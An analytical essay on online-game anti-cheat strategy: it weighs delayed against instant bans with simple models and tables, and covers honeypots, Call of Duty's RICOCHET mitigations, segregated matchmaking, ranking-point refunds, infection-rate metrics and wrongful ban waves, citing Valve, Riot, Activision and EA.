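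If an operator runs a random subset of its checks each session, occasional testers learn little, but regular cheaters still get caught. Suppose the operator has 40 checks, only one of which can detect a certain cheat, and sends each player eight at random every session. The chance of catching the cheat in any one session is 8/40, or 20%, so a cheat maker who plays a single test session gets a clean result 80% of the time. He needs 14 clean sessions before the chance that the check never ran falls below 5%. A customer who plays ten sessions has an 89% chance of landing on the operator's list.

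The advantage doesn't last, though. If the cheat maker records every check that his test accounts receive, then after 20 sessions only about 0.5 of the 40 checks, on average, will remain unseen. Several accounts could complete those sessions in a day, so the operator has to replace checks as well as rotate them. Sending riskier players more checks also makes the checks easier to collect if the cheat maker can make his own accounts look risky.

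Valve has given one figure for how long a hidden check can last. In 2014 its head, Gabe Newell, described a check that Valve had withdrawn after 13 days (Rose, 2014, *Gabe Newell gives some rare insight into Valve Anti-Cheat system*). To stop people from using cheats without paying, cheat makers had made the cheats contact a server that confirmed payment. When VAC detected such a cheat, it ran a second check, searching the computer's DNS cache, a record of recently looked-up internet addresses, for one of those servers. If it found one, it sent a scrambled version of the entry to Valve, which checked the match again and marked the player for a future ban. Newell wrote that fewer than one in a thousand computers triggered the second check and that 570 cheaters "are being banned as a result" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Valve Says Its Anti-cheat System Doesn't Spy on Users*).

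Rock Paper Shotgun's *Gabe Newell Responds To Valve Anti-Cheat Spying Rumours* reports that cheat makers got round the check by altering the DNS cache on their customers' computers, and that Newell revealed the check only because it had stopped working. It lasted less than two weeks, even though Valve had delayed the bans. Newell's wording suggests that Valve was only issuing the bans when he wrote. If so, the cheat makers had already changed their products and can't have learned about the check from the bans. Somebody had probably studied the VAC code that ran on their own computer. Delaying a ban hides the result of a detection, but it doesn't protect a method that cheat makers can find by taking the anti-cheat program apart.

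The timing of a scan can also reveal a detection method. Blizzard introduced Warden, its anti-cheat system for *World of Warcraft*, in 2005. According to the US appeals court ruling in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), Blizzard immediately used Warden to ban most users of Glider, a program that played the game automatically. Glider's maker responded to this first big round of bans much as Riot would expect when bans are prompt. He changed the program to avoid detection, advertised the improvement, and began selling extra protection for $5 a month. One part of Warden scanned the computer before the player could connect, so he made Glider wait until the scan had finished. A second part checked the computer's memory periodically during play, which is harder to avoid by waiting.

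### Traps that work once

A honeypot is a trap that only cheating software would touch. Valve set one in the strategy game *Dota 2*, where cheats were reading information that the game program held but did not display. After learning how the cheats did this, Valve released a patch that added a section of data they would read but normal play never would. In February 2023 Valve banned more than 40,000 accounts that had read that section, and said it had "extremely high confidence" in every ban, according to Game Developer.

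The trap is nearly useless after the first wave, since a cheat maker who learns about it can make his program skip that section. Valve lost little by this, because it had already fixed the flaw that the cheats relied on and no longer had much need of the trap. GameSpot's *Valve Bans More Than 40,000 Players In Huge Dota 2 Cheater Purge* reports that Valve usually fights cheaters out of sight but made this case public on purpose.

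Throughout 2023, before Vanguard arrived, Riot's single-use traps in *League* also gave the company glimpses of how common scripting was, mirageofpenguins writes. In the months before his 2024 article, as many as one game in 15 worldwide, and one in five in some regions, had a scripter or a bot in it. An operator that wants such an estimate has a good reason to wait before banning the players a trap detects, because a ban would end the count.

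However, each extra day of waiting allows more cheating than the last. With the earlier cheat that gained 40 users a day, a trap records 560 users in 14 days, and by then they have cheated for a total of about 3,900 days since being recorded. After 28 days it has recorded 1,120 users, who have cheated for about 15,700 days. Doubling the wait therefore doubles the number of people caught but quadruples the cheating. On day 14, waiting one more day adds 40 names but lets 560 known cheaters keep playing, which is 14 more days of cheating for each new name. On day 28, it is 28 more days for each new name. This ratio rises even faster if new customers join more slowly over time.

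If a cheat maker finds the trap on day 10, the operator can still ban the 400 people already recorded. It should do so immediately, because the list has stopped growing and there is no longer a secret to protect.

### How long Riot waits

Time to action in *League* fell from more than 45 games to fewer than 10, or from about nine days to less than two for someone who plays five games a day.

The fall doesn't mean that Riot decided to wait less. Time to action counts every game before the ban, including those before Riot detected anything. mirageofpenguins attributes part of the improvement to Vanguard's independence from *League*'s own update schedule, so some of the 45 games were probably played while Riot waited for the next patch. The figure also leaves out cheaters Riot has never caught. And an average can combine very different delays. If Riot banned nine cheaters in ten after two games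 and the tenth after 70, the average would be 8.8 games, and the makers of the most sophisticated cheats would still face a delay of two weeks.

Time to detection is harder to measure because nobody tells Riot when a new cheat appears. When Riot releases a new detection, it estimates the cheat's age from the oldest combination of account and computer that the detection identifies for the first time. If that combination is 12 days old, the cheat probably appeared about 12 days ago. The method should work best when cheaters use new accounts. If a player had used the same account and computer honestly for two years before buying the cheat, the estimate could be far too high.

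Riot uses the two measures together because it believes faster bans also bring the next version of a cheat sooner. mirageofpenguins calls detection "extremely fast right now" but expects it to slow as cheats become more advanced and their sellers go underground. He gives no figure for how much a faster ban slows the next detection, the figure an enforcement team would most need.

A burst of bans that looks like a planned wave from outside may also have an ordinary cause. Riot banned 35,000 *League* scripters in just under 48 hours, starting on 8 July 2024. mirageofpenguins attributes the spike to the anti-cheat team's return from a week's summer break.

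Total bans are even less useful for working out a delay, because a developer could reach the same total by banning each cheater after one match or after 50. Krafton, which develops the shooter *PUBG*, reported permanently banning 60,000 to 100,000 accounts a week, according to PC Gamer's *PUBG dev says it bans up to 100,000 accounts a week*.

### When a delay is worth it

A simple model can show what a delay has to achieve. Suppose the operator takes S days to detect a new version of a cheat, then waits D days before banning anyone. After the bans, the cheat maker takes his cheat offline to repair it, for R days if the ban was instant or R′ days if it was delayed. R′ may be larger than R because the delay leaves him with less information about what went wrong. Then he releases a new version and the cycle starts again.

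With instant bans, each version works for S days and the cheat is then offline for R days. It is therefore usable for this share of the time:

S / (S + R)

With delayed bans, the share is:

(S + D) / (S + D + R′)

The delay reduces cheating only if the second share is smaller than the first. Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives (S + D)(S + R) < S(S + D + R′). After removing the terms that appear on both sides, (S + D)R < SR′ remains, and dividing by S gives:

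R′ > R(1 + D/S)

Suppose the operator needs 10 days to detect a new version and then waits 14 days to ban, and an instant ban would keep the cheat offline for two days. Then R′ must exceed 2 × (1 + 14/10), or 4.8 days. If the delayed ban keeps the cheat offline for less time than that, customers can use it for more of the year than they could with instant bans.

The previous example, with 16 components and one signature, gives some values for R′. Rewriting one component takes two days, and four simultaneous tests take 14 days. The cheat maker's actions during those 14 days matter a great deal.

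| What happens | Days usable per version | Days offline | Share of time usable | Versions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant ban, two-day repair | 10 | 2 | 83% | 30 |
| Delayed ban, two-day repair | 24 | 2 | 92% | 14 |
| Delayed ban, break-even | 24 | 4.8 | 83% | 13 |
| Delayed ban, seller goes offline while he tests | 24 | 16 | 60% | 9 |
| Delayed ban, seller stays open while he tests | 38 | 2 | 95% | 9 |

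If the seller closes while he looks for the fault, the delay is a clear success. If he stays open, his cheat works for 95% of the time, because customers can keep using the detected version until the next wave. They will lose their accounts, but many can replace them cheaply. The status pages on most cheat shops suggest that a seller's reputation suffers if he keeps selling a cheat that gets people banned, but a seller who cares less about repeat customers has good reason to stay open. The operator can find out whether a seller closes by watching his shop after a wave.

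The speed of detection matters too. The next table shows how many days a delayed ban must keep the cheat offline to break even with an instant ban that would keep it offline for two days.

| Deliberate delay | Operator detects in 2 days | In 10 days | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 days | 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 14 days | 16.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 28 days | 30.0 | 7.6 | 3.9 |

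An operator that takes a month to detect a new version of a cheat loses little by waiting another two weeks, since the cheat has already worked for 30 days. The same delay does more harm if detection takes only two days. Each version then works for 16 days instead of two, and the repair has to take eight times as long to make up for it. So as an operator gets better at detection, it should usually shorten its delays. Riot's figures for *League* are at least consistent with this. If detection takes ten days, a two-day delay would have to add only 0.4 days, or about ten hours, to the repair.

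So far S has been the same with instant and delayed bans, which leaves out Riot's warning that fast bans slow later detections. With instant bans, the operator in the example has to detect 30 versions a year. With a delayed ban that gives other players the same result, it has to detect 13. If the heavier workload of instant bans doubled detection time from 10 days to 20, each version would work for 20 days after its release, and the cheat would be usable 91% of the time. The delayed ban would then have to keep the cheat offline for only 2.4 days to do as well, compared with 4.8 before. The doubling is invented, and any real slowdown would depend on the operator's staff.

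The operator may also run out of detection methods. mirageofpenguins argues that if cheaters could read Riot's methods, they would exhaust the supply faster than Riot could invent new ones. Suppose an operator can devise 15 new detections a year for a particular cheat. With instant bans and a 12-day cycle, it uses up all 15 in 180 days. The cheat then works uninterrupted for the other 185, so it is usable for 92% of the year. With a break-even delay, the 15 detections last 432 days, and the share stays at 83%. For an operator short of new detections, this is a stronger reason to wait than the extra days of repair.

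But the cheat maker has limits too, and Newell said in 2014 that his goal was to make cheats cost their makers and users more than they could expect to gain. Instant bans force the maker in the example to spend 61 days a year on repairs. With delayed bans he spends only 28, if each repair takes no longer than before. Delay also leaves the operator with 14 versions to detect instead of 30, but other players meet the cheat more often. Riot had nearly 30 people working on Vanguard in 2024, and a small cheat maker may give up long before a team that size. An operator with that advantage may do better to ban quickly and keep the cheat maker busy with repairs.

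## Protecting other players until the ban

While an operator waits to ban a cheater it has detected, honest players keep losing to that cheater. Riot Games, which delays some of its *Valorant* bans, concedes that the delay comes at the expense of the small number of people who meet him in the meantime.

Riot's figures for *League of Legends* give a rough idea of how much other players suffer. A match has ten players, so a cheater spoils it for five opponents and four teammates. An honest player wins about half his matches, while scripters at their best win 80%, which is three extra wins in ten matches. Each extra win is an extra loss for five opponents, which makes 15 extra losses. Ordinary scripters probably gain less. In 2019, according to mirageofpenguins, scripters playing marksmen, the characters that benefit most from fast clicking, won about ten percentage points more often than honest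 players. At a win rate of 60%, a scripter causes five extra losses in ten matches.

| Matches before the ban | Times an honest player shares a match with him | Extra losses if he wins 60% | Extra losses if he wins 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (roughly Riot's average with Vanguard) | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| 45 (roughly the average before Vanguard) | 405 | 23 | 68 |
| 70 (14 days at five matches a day) | 630 | 35 | 105 |

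An operator can reduce this harm by choosing which cheaters to leave in the game. In 2020, mirageofpenguins wrote that Riot was banning the most noticeable *League* scripters first and adding random delays before banning the least effective ones, whom players would not have noticed. By the figures above, a scripter who wins 60% of his matches can play three times as many matches as one who wins 80% before doing the same damage.

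This works in *League* because a script that dodges slowly enough to look human loses much of its advantage. In a shooter, a careful wallhack user can be hard to notice and still win far more than he should, so the operator needs another way to protect the cheater's opponents.

### Weakening the cheater

The operator can change the game so that a detected cheater does less harm while he keeps playing. Activision, which publishes the shooter series *Call of Duty*, has built several of these changes, called mitigations, into its anti-cheat system, RICOCHET. The company keeps some known cheaters in the game to study them, and uses what it learns to detect other people with similar software.

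Blizzard's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* announced the first of these, Damage Shield, in 2022. When the server detects a player tampering with the game, it stops his shots from doing serious damage, but he remains as easy to kill as before. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report*, also from 2022, explains that the shots still do a little damage so that the victim can tell where they come from and shoot back. Meanwhile, Activision collects information about the cheater's computer.

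Cloaking hides honest players from the cheater, along with their bullets and the sounds they make. If the server stops sending him their positions, even a wallhack can't show him where they are. Honest players may only notice somebody turning in circles, apparently confused. Disarm takes away all the cheater's weapons, including his fists, so he can't attack other players. Both measures give Activision more time to analyse the cheater's tactics and the data from his machine.

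Hallucinations produce data of their own. Activision's 2023 *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* describes them as decoys that copy the movements of a real player in the match and supply the same information a cheat would normally read. Only players RICOCHET has flagged see the decoys, so known cheaters waste time on what looks like another opponent.

Activision can also hide a decoy near a suspected cheater, where only cheating software would reveal it. A player who aims at the decoy or otherwise reacts to it shows that he is cheating. Valve's trap in *Dota 2* worked similarly, but Activision can target one player with a decoy. Decoys are especially useful against wallhacks, which behavioural models mostly miss.

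A mitigation can also disturb the players it is meant to protect. Activision developed one called Quicksand, which slowed or froze cheaters and sometimes scrambled their controls, so that pressing forward might move them backward. It worked well in testing, but Activision shelved it because enemies moving very slowly distracted the other players.

The cheater's teammates can suffer too. Suppose that Disarm cuts his win rate in a five-against-five game to 30%. In ten matches, his team wins three instead of five, so his four teammates take eight extra losses in total. That is about half the 15 he would have caused at full strength, and these teammates may never have met him before.

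Even so, a mitigation could make a long delay much easier to justify. In the earlier model, with 10 days to detection, a 14-day wait and a two-day repair, a cheat was usable 92% of the time, compared with 83% for instant bans. If a mitigation removes 80% of the harm during the wait, the 14 days count as only 2.8 days of ordinary cheating, and the share falls to 12.8/26, or 49%. Removing just one-sixth of that harm would be enough to match the 83% for instant bans.

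### How long cheaters stay in the dark

The 49% figure depends on the cheat maker learning nothing until the bans. Activision wrote in 2023 that mitigations keep cheaters "in the dark", but a year earlier it had acknowledged that cheaters under Damage Shield eventually realise they have been detected. Most of the clips players had posted online showed Damage Shield, because both the shooter and the target could recognise it.

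Activision has also told cheaters what to look for by naming the mitigations and describing their effects in its posts. *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat* (2024), its public overview of the system, directs players to more information about the active ones. *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025), from late summer, describes weapons vanishing and cars exploding when certain players get in. Those players then asked on social media why it had happened.

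A cheat maker can discover Damage Shield without waiting for complaints. He can put two of his own accounts in the same match and have one shoot the other. A weapon normally does a known amount of damage, so a few shots are enough. He could find which of 16 components the operator has detected by testing four builds this way in an afternoon. Instant bans would let him do the same, but he would lose his test accounts a little sooner.

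If customers notice the mitigation after one day and the cheat maker then takes two days to repair the cheat, each cycle lasts 13 days. The cheat works fully for ten of those days and does a fifth of its usual harm for one, so average harm is 10.2/13, or 78%, of the full level. This is only slightly better than the 83% for instant bans. To keep the advantage of a long delay, the operator would have to exempt suspected test accounts from the mitigation or wait before starting it, and waiting exposes other players to the full cheat again.

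A hidden Hallucination is much harder to notice because nothing happens to the cheater when he reacts to it. But a cheat maker could put a suspected account and a clean account in the same match and look for a character that only one of them sees.

Some of Activision's measures are obvious to the cheater. In 2023, Activision added Splat to *RICOCHET*, which disables a cheater's parachute so he falls to his death. If he has already landed, Splat can turn a small jump into a fatal 10,000-foot drop. Activision hesitates to call it a mitigation because it is "immediately obvious when it happens". A cheater learns about as much from it as from an instant ban. But Activision also wants honest players to see that it is protecting them, which is why it shows the RICOCHET logo in the list of kills during a match. Signs that everyone in the match can see also alert the cheater.

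Activision bans most cheaters as soon as it detects them, so other players need little protection from them before the ban. Even so, mitigations disrupted more than 55,000 cheaters in August 2025. By July 2026, according to XboxDynasty's *Call of Duty*, Activision removed confirmed cheaters from matches an average of about six minutes after detection, though it still delayed some bans to hide its methods. It seems to keep a minority of cheaters in play to study them. Information about a cheater's machine may be worth having even if he realizes what is happening within one match.

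It is harder to tell how well mitigations protect other players. Activision claimed in 2023 that in *Modern Warfare II* it had applied mitigations to four players for every one that players reported, but its explanation of the figure gave three. Either way, reports are a poor measure of cheating. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (March 2025) says that more than 60% of cheating reports in *Call of Duty: Warzone* accused console players, very few of whom cheat.

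Riot Games can openly make cheating harder for some players by requiring them to switch on Windows security features before they play *Valorant* again. It does this with suspicious players who may not have cheated, and with some cheaters it wants to give another chance. A cheater who gets another chance and cheats again may play more matches before his ban, but Riot says the overall share of matches with cheaters doesn't rise.

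### Giving back what players lost

An operator can also repair some of the damage after the ban. In 2024, Riot promised to return the ranking points that *Valorant* players lost to cheaters. It released the feature, Ranked Rollbacks, on 18 March 2025 in the Americas and 19 March elsewhere (Arévalo-Östberg, 2025, *VALORANT Patch 10.05 Notes*).

Riot Games' *VALORANT Patch Notes 10.05* sets out the refund rules at launch. Players who have lost points in a match against a confirmed cheater within the last week get a message telling them how many they will get back. To receive the refund, they must finish one more competitive match, win or lose, before the end of the current Act, one of the periods into which Riot divides the competitive year. Riot also limits how much it refunds in each Act.

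The time limit matters if Riot delays the ban. Suppose a cheater plays five matches a day for 14 days after Riot detects him. If the refund covers only the week before his ban, his opponents in 35 of those 70 matches get nothing back. To repair all the harm from a delay, an operator must make the refund period at least as long as the delay. When Activision announced refunds for ranked *Call of Duty* matches in 2025, it planned to start with the previous two weeks, which would cover all 70 matches in this example.

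The limit on the amount can also leave players short. A writer for the esports site bo3.gg received only nine points after losing considerably more, and Riot's support staff told him about the limit for each Act. Riot does not appear to have told him what it was. The Chinese version of the game gives more detail, according to bo3.gg's *Chinese VALORANT Client Reveals RR Compensation Formula for Cheater Matches*. There the refund is:

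Refund = points lost × 0.5ⁿ

Here n is the number of major ranks between the player's rank during the match and their rank now. A player who lost 18 points to a cheater and has since moved from Silver to Gold gets 9 back. Refunds are limited to 50 points a match and 250 a week. These rules may not apply outside China.

Refunds leave another distortion if the cheater's teammates keep the points they won. Suppose each of his five opponents lost 20 points and each of his four teammates gained 20. The refund gives the opponents back their 100 points, but the teammates keep the 80 they won with his help. Activision planned to take points away from people it detected playing with cheaters, and THESPIKE.GG reports that the shooter *Rainbow Six Siege* adjusts the rankings of affected players after wins as well as losses.

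*League of Legends* has a similar refund. Since patch 25.06, players get back the points they lost to an active cheater once Riot has detected and suspended him (Enriquez, *League of Legends now refund LP when a cheater ruins your game*). Because the refund follows the ban, the cheat maker learns little new from it.

In the extraction shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite*, players who die lose the equipment they brought into the match. The game's own article, *Inside the War Against Cheaters in Arena Breakout*, says the developers returned 317.6 billion Koen, the game's currency, to players in its fourth season, but that compensation can't fix the frustration.

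### Matching suspects with each other

An operator can protect other players during an investigation by matching suspected cheaters only with each other. *Call of Duty* has done this for years. Raevenlord reported the plan in 2020 in *Suspected Call of Duty Cheaters to be Matchmade Together*, and Activision now calls it Limited Matchmaking. An account enters the separate pool as soon as it looks suspicious, for example after a sudden change in behaviour or improbable results from a brand-new player. Activision then gathers evidence and decides whether to ban the player or return them to normal matches.

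In March 2025, Activision reported that it had placed fewer than 0.15% of players under these limits. But if one member of a group is under suspicion, the whole group has to play in the limited pool, because otherwise a suspect could escape it by joining a friend. By late summer, more than 75% of the people in the pool were there because of somebody else in their group. Many of them could not tell whether Activision suspected them personally, so Activision began to notify players about their own status and that of their group. The notices are meant to avoid confusing innocent players, but they also give up secrecy because cheat makers can read them.

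A small pool also makes for poor matches. Suppose 100,000 people are playing and 150 of them are suspects. If three friends join each suspect, the pool holds 600 people, enough for six battle royale matches of 100 players. After dividing them by region, game mode and skill, the operator may not be able to fill even one. Activision had this problem with a separate pool for players whose computers fail its security checks, some only because of faulty hardware or firmware. There are so few of these players that Activision limits them to one playlist in *Black Ops 7* and one in *Warzone*, according to its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026).

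Riot has chosen not to build a separate game mode for cheaters. In 2024 mirageofpenguins called the idea of a "Cheater's Island" amusing but said that Riot had taken a different approach. Riot had explained its objections more fully in 2017, when it answered a question about separating unsportsmanlike players (reproduced on devtrackers.gg). It wanted those players to have a real chance to reform and thought they were unlikely to do so if they met only each other. They would also wait a long time for badly balanced matches, and building and running the system would take staff time away from work that Riot thought more useful.

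The argument about reform is much weaker for cheaters, because Riot soon had to ban nearly all the scripters it had forgiven. The other objections still apply, and Activision's restricted playlists suggest that the shortage of players is a real problem.

Riot once separated bots in much the same way. According to mirageofpenguins, it restricted them to one little-used *League* mode, where they played so badly that the matchmaking system paired them with each other. When Riot closed that mode, the bots moved to others and player reports doubled overnight. Riot then suspended only the bots that people were likely to meet. Before long, about 80% of the bots used to level accounts were playing in complete teams of five against the game's own computer opponents, where nobody saw them. They no longer spoiled matches directly, but they were still preparing accounts for cheaters to buy.

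### Harm that an operator can undo

These remedies work because the operator controls nearly everything that a cheater can damage. Through its server, it controls whether a bullet hurts anybody and who plays in which match. Ranking points, equipment and game currency exist in its records, so it can restore them weeks later. Even if the operator does nothing to weaken the cheats, a cheater directly harms only the people in his matches, and an operator with good records can identify them.

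A refund of ranking points can't make up for an evening spent losing or for being knocked out of a prize-money tournament by a cheater, and it can't bring back a player who has quit in disgust. But most of the harm from one more week of cheating is small and repairable, so an operator can reasonably accept some of it to keep a detection method secret. An AI company could weaken its answers to a detected jailbreak attacker, as Damage Shield weakens a cheater's shots, but it can't take back a correct answer the attacker has already copied.

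## Measuring the effect and correcting wrong bans

An operator that leaves known cheaters in the game for another two weeks should be able to show that the delay benefits other players. A delay might make each signature last longer and catch more users, reduce the number of matches with a cheater, raise the price of cheats, or keep cheats offline for longer. But some of these measures improve even when the delay doesn't benefit other players.

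In this example, a cheat gains 40 users a day, the operator needs 10 days to detect each version, and banned users never return. With instant bans, the operator bans 400 people on day 10, the cheat maker repairs the cheat in two days, and the next version starts with no users. The table compares this with delaying bans by 14 days, both when the repair still takes two days and when the cheat maker stops selling for 16 days to look for the fault.

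| | Instant bans | 14-day delay, 2 days offline | 14-day delay, 16 days offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from detection to the next version | 2 | 16 | 30 |
| Users caught per signature | 400 | 960 | 960 |
| Bans a year | 12,200 | 13,500 | 8,800 |
| Share of time the cheat is usable | 83% | 92% | 60% |
| Cheaters on an average day | 167 | 443 | 288 |

If the repair still takes two days, the delay has failed, but only the last two rows show this. The signature lasts eight times as long, and it catches more than twice as many people only because more of them had time to buy the cheat.

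Even when the seller closes for 16 days, other players meet more cheaters than they would with instant bans, because each version has had 24 days to gain customers. The delayed ban would have to keep the cheat offline for 45 days to bring the average back down to 167. The earlier break-even figure of 4.8 days applies to a fixed group of customers who all return after each ban. An operator therefore loses more by delaying bans when its bans are better at keeping people out.

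### Bans, blocked attempts and infected matches

The number of bans is a poor guide to how many people are cheating. If 1,000 cheaters replace their accounts after every ban, an operator that bans each account after two days issues 3,500 bans a week. An operator that waits 14 days issues 500, even though the same 1,000 people are still cheating.

A large ban total may also have little to do with cheating in matches. Club386's *Valve just banned nearly a million Counter-Strike 2 bots* describes a wave of 960,000 bans against accounts that farmed in-game items, which people can sell for real money. The wave may have hurt that trade, but the total doesn't show whether an honest player is now less likely to face someone using an aimbot.

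Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the shooter *Battlefield 6*, therefore mainly tracks the match infection rate, the share of matches with at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. EA_Leeuw argues in an anti-cheat update for the game's first season that bans don't mean much if the company hasn't protected people's matches. EA bans all confirmed cheaters, according to its community manager EA_Rtas. It identifies suspected cheaters partly from weaker evidence, such as player reports and videos on social media.

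The rate was about 2% in the week after launch. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) metrics for June and two earlier updates show that the rate has since moved quite differently from the number of cheating attempts EA blocks.

| Month | Attempts blocked | Match infection rate during the month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 580,389 | 2.0–3.1% |
| April 2026 | 168,568 | 2.4–5.0% |
| June 2026 | 226,592 | 5.5–6.6% |

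Between December and June, blocked attempts fell by 61% while the infection rate at least doubled. Nobody could tell from the blocked attempts alone whether cheaters had given up or EA was stopping fewer of them. The number of blocked attempts also depends on how many people are playing.

The number of cheat sellers reporting problems is no better as a measure. In June, 107 of the 112 cheat programs, sellers and communities EA tracked reported problems, yet the infection rate ended the month at 6.59%. EA counts a product as having problems if even one feature breaks, so customers may have kept using it or moved to one of the other five.

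PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* questions how EA can count the cheaters it can't find. Including suspects in the infection rate helps, but the rate still misses cheaters who arouse no suspicion. EA also revises the figures as it learns more. It lowered the rate for the start of April from 2.97% to 2.39% and raised the rate for the start of June from 5.09% to 5.52%. An operator that compares a month of instant bans with a month of delayed ones should wait for both figures to settle, or it may mistake a revision for an effect of the ban timing.

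The April figures also give some idea of how waiting can harm other players. According to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) metrics for that month, the infection rate climbed from 2.39% to 4.95% by the 19th while EA was concentrating on detections for release with the next season. As the rate neared 5%, EA released a few detections for specific cheats early. At least part of the wait was development time, and EA was holding back detections rather than bans, but other players still met about twice as many infected matches in the meantime.

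### *League of Legends* before and after Vanguard

Riot's figures for *League of Legends* look like a clear success. A few months after Vanguard arrived in 2024, only one ranked game in 200 had a scripter in it, mirageofpenguins reports, and the share had fallen below 1% for the first time in nearly four years. (The earlier figure of one game in 15 included bots, so the two aren't comparable.)

This 0.5% isn't directly comparable with *Battlefield*'s 6.59%, because the number of players per match differs and EA also counts suspected cheaters. With ten players in a match, 0.5% means about one cheater for every 2,000 players. If every *Battlefield* match had 64 players, 6.59% would mean about one in 940. *Battlefield*'s infection rate is 13 times as high, but on that assumption the share of players who cheat is only about twice as high.

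Delay probably had little to do with Riot's improvement. mirageofpenguins attributes a significant part of the immediate fall to Vanguard's preventive features, which block cheats outright, and he attributes further reductions to detections and hardware bans. Cheats also became less effective. Vanguard made it hard to use the kind that works inside the game, so many cheaters switched to programs that read the screen, which he describes as not very good.

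Over the same period, time to action fell from more than 45 games to fewer than 10, so cheating fell as bans came sooner. This can't count as evidence for delay, but it doesn't show that Riot's remaining delay is useless either, since the rate might have fallen less without it. To separate the effects, Riot would have had to change the timing of its bans while leaving Vanguard and the hardware bans unchanged.

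### Cheat prices and uptime

The best outside evidence on what anti-cheat systems achieve comes from a 2024 market study by Collins and colleagues. They ranked the systems in 11 shooters using 14 tests, such as altering a game file, injecting code into the game or attaching a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs. They ran each test in the game's menu and during play, where they waited up to two full games for a response. They counted an attempt as prevented if it failed immediately, or if the game crashed or banned the account in the same session. The ranking also considered how severe the response was.

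They then collected prices from 21 cheat sites and checked the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to see how often sellers listed each cheat as working. Cheats cost more for games with stronger anti-cheat systems, with a correlation of 0.948 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Sellers also listed cheats for these games as working less of the time, with a correlation of −0.765. The number of people playing a game had almost no relationship with the price of its cheats.

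| Game | Anti-cheat rank out of 11 | Mean uptime | Cheats tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | 1 | 50.0% | 17 |
| *Fortnite* | 2 | 69.8% | 29 |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | 8 | 72.4% | 15 |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | joint 9 | 86.2% | 11 |
| *Battlefield 1* | 11 | 98.0% | 3 |

The correlations are uncertain because they come from only 11 games. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.99 for price and −0.94 to −0.31 for uptime, so the correlation with price is strong, while the one with uptime could be anywhere from modest to very strong. The averages also leave out differences between cheats for the same game. For every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, at least one cheat stayed up for the whole period, so even a *Valorant* cheater willing to switch products could have kept cheating.

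The study contains almost nothing about delay. The researchers marked delayed bans with a separate symbol in their results but did not analyse whether those bans affected price or uptime. They also left out signature scanning, the kind of detection a delay is most likely to protect, because they did not want to buy real cheats and run them in live matches. Riot and Valve have both used delayed bans, yet cheats for *Valorant* were offline half the time and cheats for *Counter-Strike 2* only 14% of the time.

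Uptime is a misleading way to judge silent detection because a status page can only show what the seller knows. If an operator records every user of a cheat for 14 days before banning them, the page will show 14 days of perfect service. Prices are also hard to interpret. A delay may reduce the cheat maker's costs because he has to produce fewer new versions a year, but he may also lose customers when many are banned at once.

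The uptime data do help estimate how long a repair takes. After a patch to *The Finals* that mentioned changes to its anti-cheat policy, five cheats went offline for between two and seven days. The model in the section on how long to wait used a two-day repair. With a seven-day repair, a 14-day delay would have to keep the cheat offline for 16.8 days to break even. But some of this downtime may be unrelated to detection. As Collins and colleagues explain in *Watching the Watchers*, an update can move the memory locations where a cheat looks for its information, and the cheat maker then has to find them again.

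### Testing the timing alone

No published study seems to compare instant and delayed bans for the same cheat. Alangari and Alharbi's review of 88 papers compares defences by how well they detect cheats, how much they slow the game, how much they intrude on privacy and how well they scale. Its criteria do not include when the ban should come.

The question is hard for outsiders to study because they rarely know when an operator detected a player. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011) could date each ban only as "on or before" the day the researchers first saw it on a player's profile. If they had checked profiles once a month, a steady stream of bans would have looked like 12 waves a year.

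*Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) had exact ban dates from a game company but not the dates when players began to cheat, so it estimated those from performance. It assumed that a player started cheating on the first day when their kill ratio was at least 0.8 and their kills were on average no more than 140 seconds apart. By this estimate, cheaters played for an average of four days before their bans, and most often for two.

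The estimate is rough because the average kill ratio in a sample of 651 players banned over three days was 0.77, so a typical cheater would have fallen below the 0.8 threshold. Even an exact figure would combine the time the company took to detect a cheater with any time it deliberately waited before banning them. The Instagram experiment described earlier, which compared immediate blocks with delayed removals, is the closest to a proper test, but it did not involve bans.

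A game operator could run its own experiment. It would have to assign each cheat, rather than each player, to instant or delayed bans, because a single banned customer can warn the cheat's maker, and that affects everyone else using the cheat. It could then compare the two groups by how long the cheats stayed offline after the bans and how many matches cheaters played.

Finding enough cheats is difficult. Suppose times offline have a standard deviation of five days (an invented figure), and the operator wants to detect a difference between two days offline and the break-even figure of 4.8. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting it, the operator needs about 50 cheats in each group. EA has 112 active products and sellers on its list, which is only just enough for one round, and some of them resell the same cheats. A smaller operator would have to repeat the test over several rounds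 of bans.

### When one rule bans many honest players

Wrong bans do more harm in a batch, because a faulty rule can ban everyone who has the same graphics driver, while misjudging one player's aim harms only that player.

This happened in *Counter-Strike 2* in October 2023. A driver from the chip maker AMD had added a feature called Anti-Lag+, which shortens the delay between a player's input and the picture on screen. It worked by redirecting functions in the game's own code, as many cheats do, and VAC banned people who switched it on. On 13 October, in a warning quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve warns Counter-Strike 2 players*, Valve told AMD customers not to use the feature and promised to reverse the bans once AMD had updated the driver. Valve announced the reversals on 19 October, according to GGRecon's *Counter-Strike 2 bans for AMD Anti-Lag+ users set to be “reversed”*.

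On 4 December an update to the game set off another wave of wrong bans. Valve said the next day that it had fixed the problem and was reversing the bans (TechRaptor, *Valve Launches Wave of Counter-Strike 2 VAC Bans, Seemingly Hits Non-Cheaters*, 2023). PCGamesN's *New Counter-Strike 2 update accidentally VAC bans people* reports that players then complained that their trust factor had dropped. The trust factor is Valve's measure of how fairly someone plays, and it can affect which matches they get. If the complaints were right, reversing the bans did not undo all their effects. An operator that reverses a ban should also check every score or restriction that depended on it.

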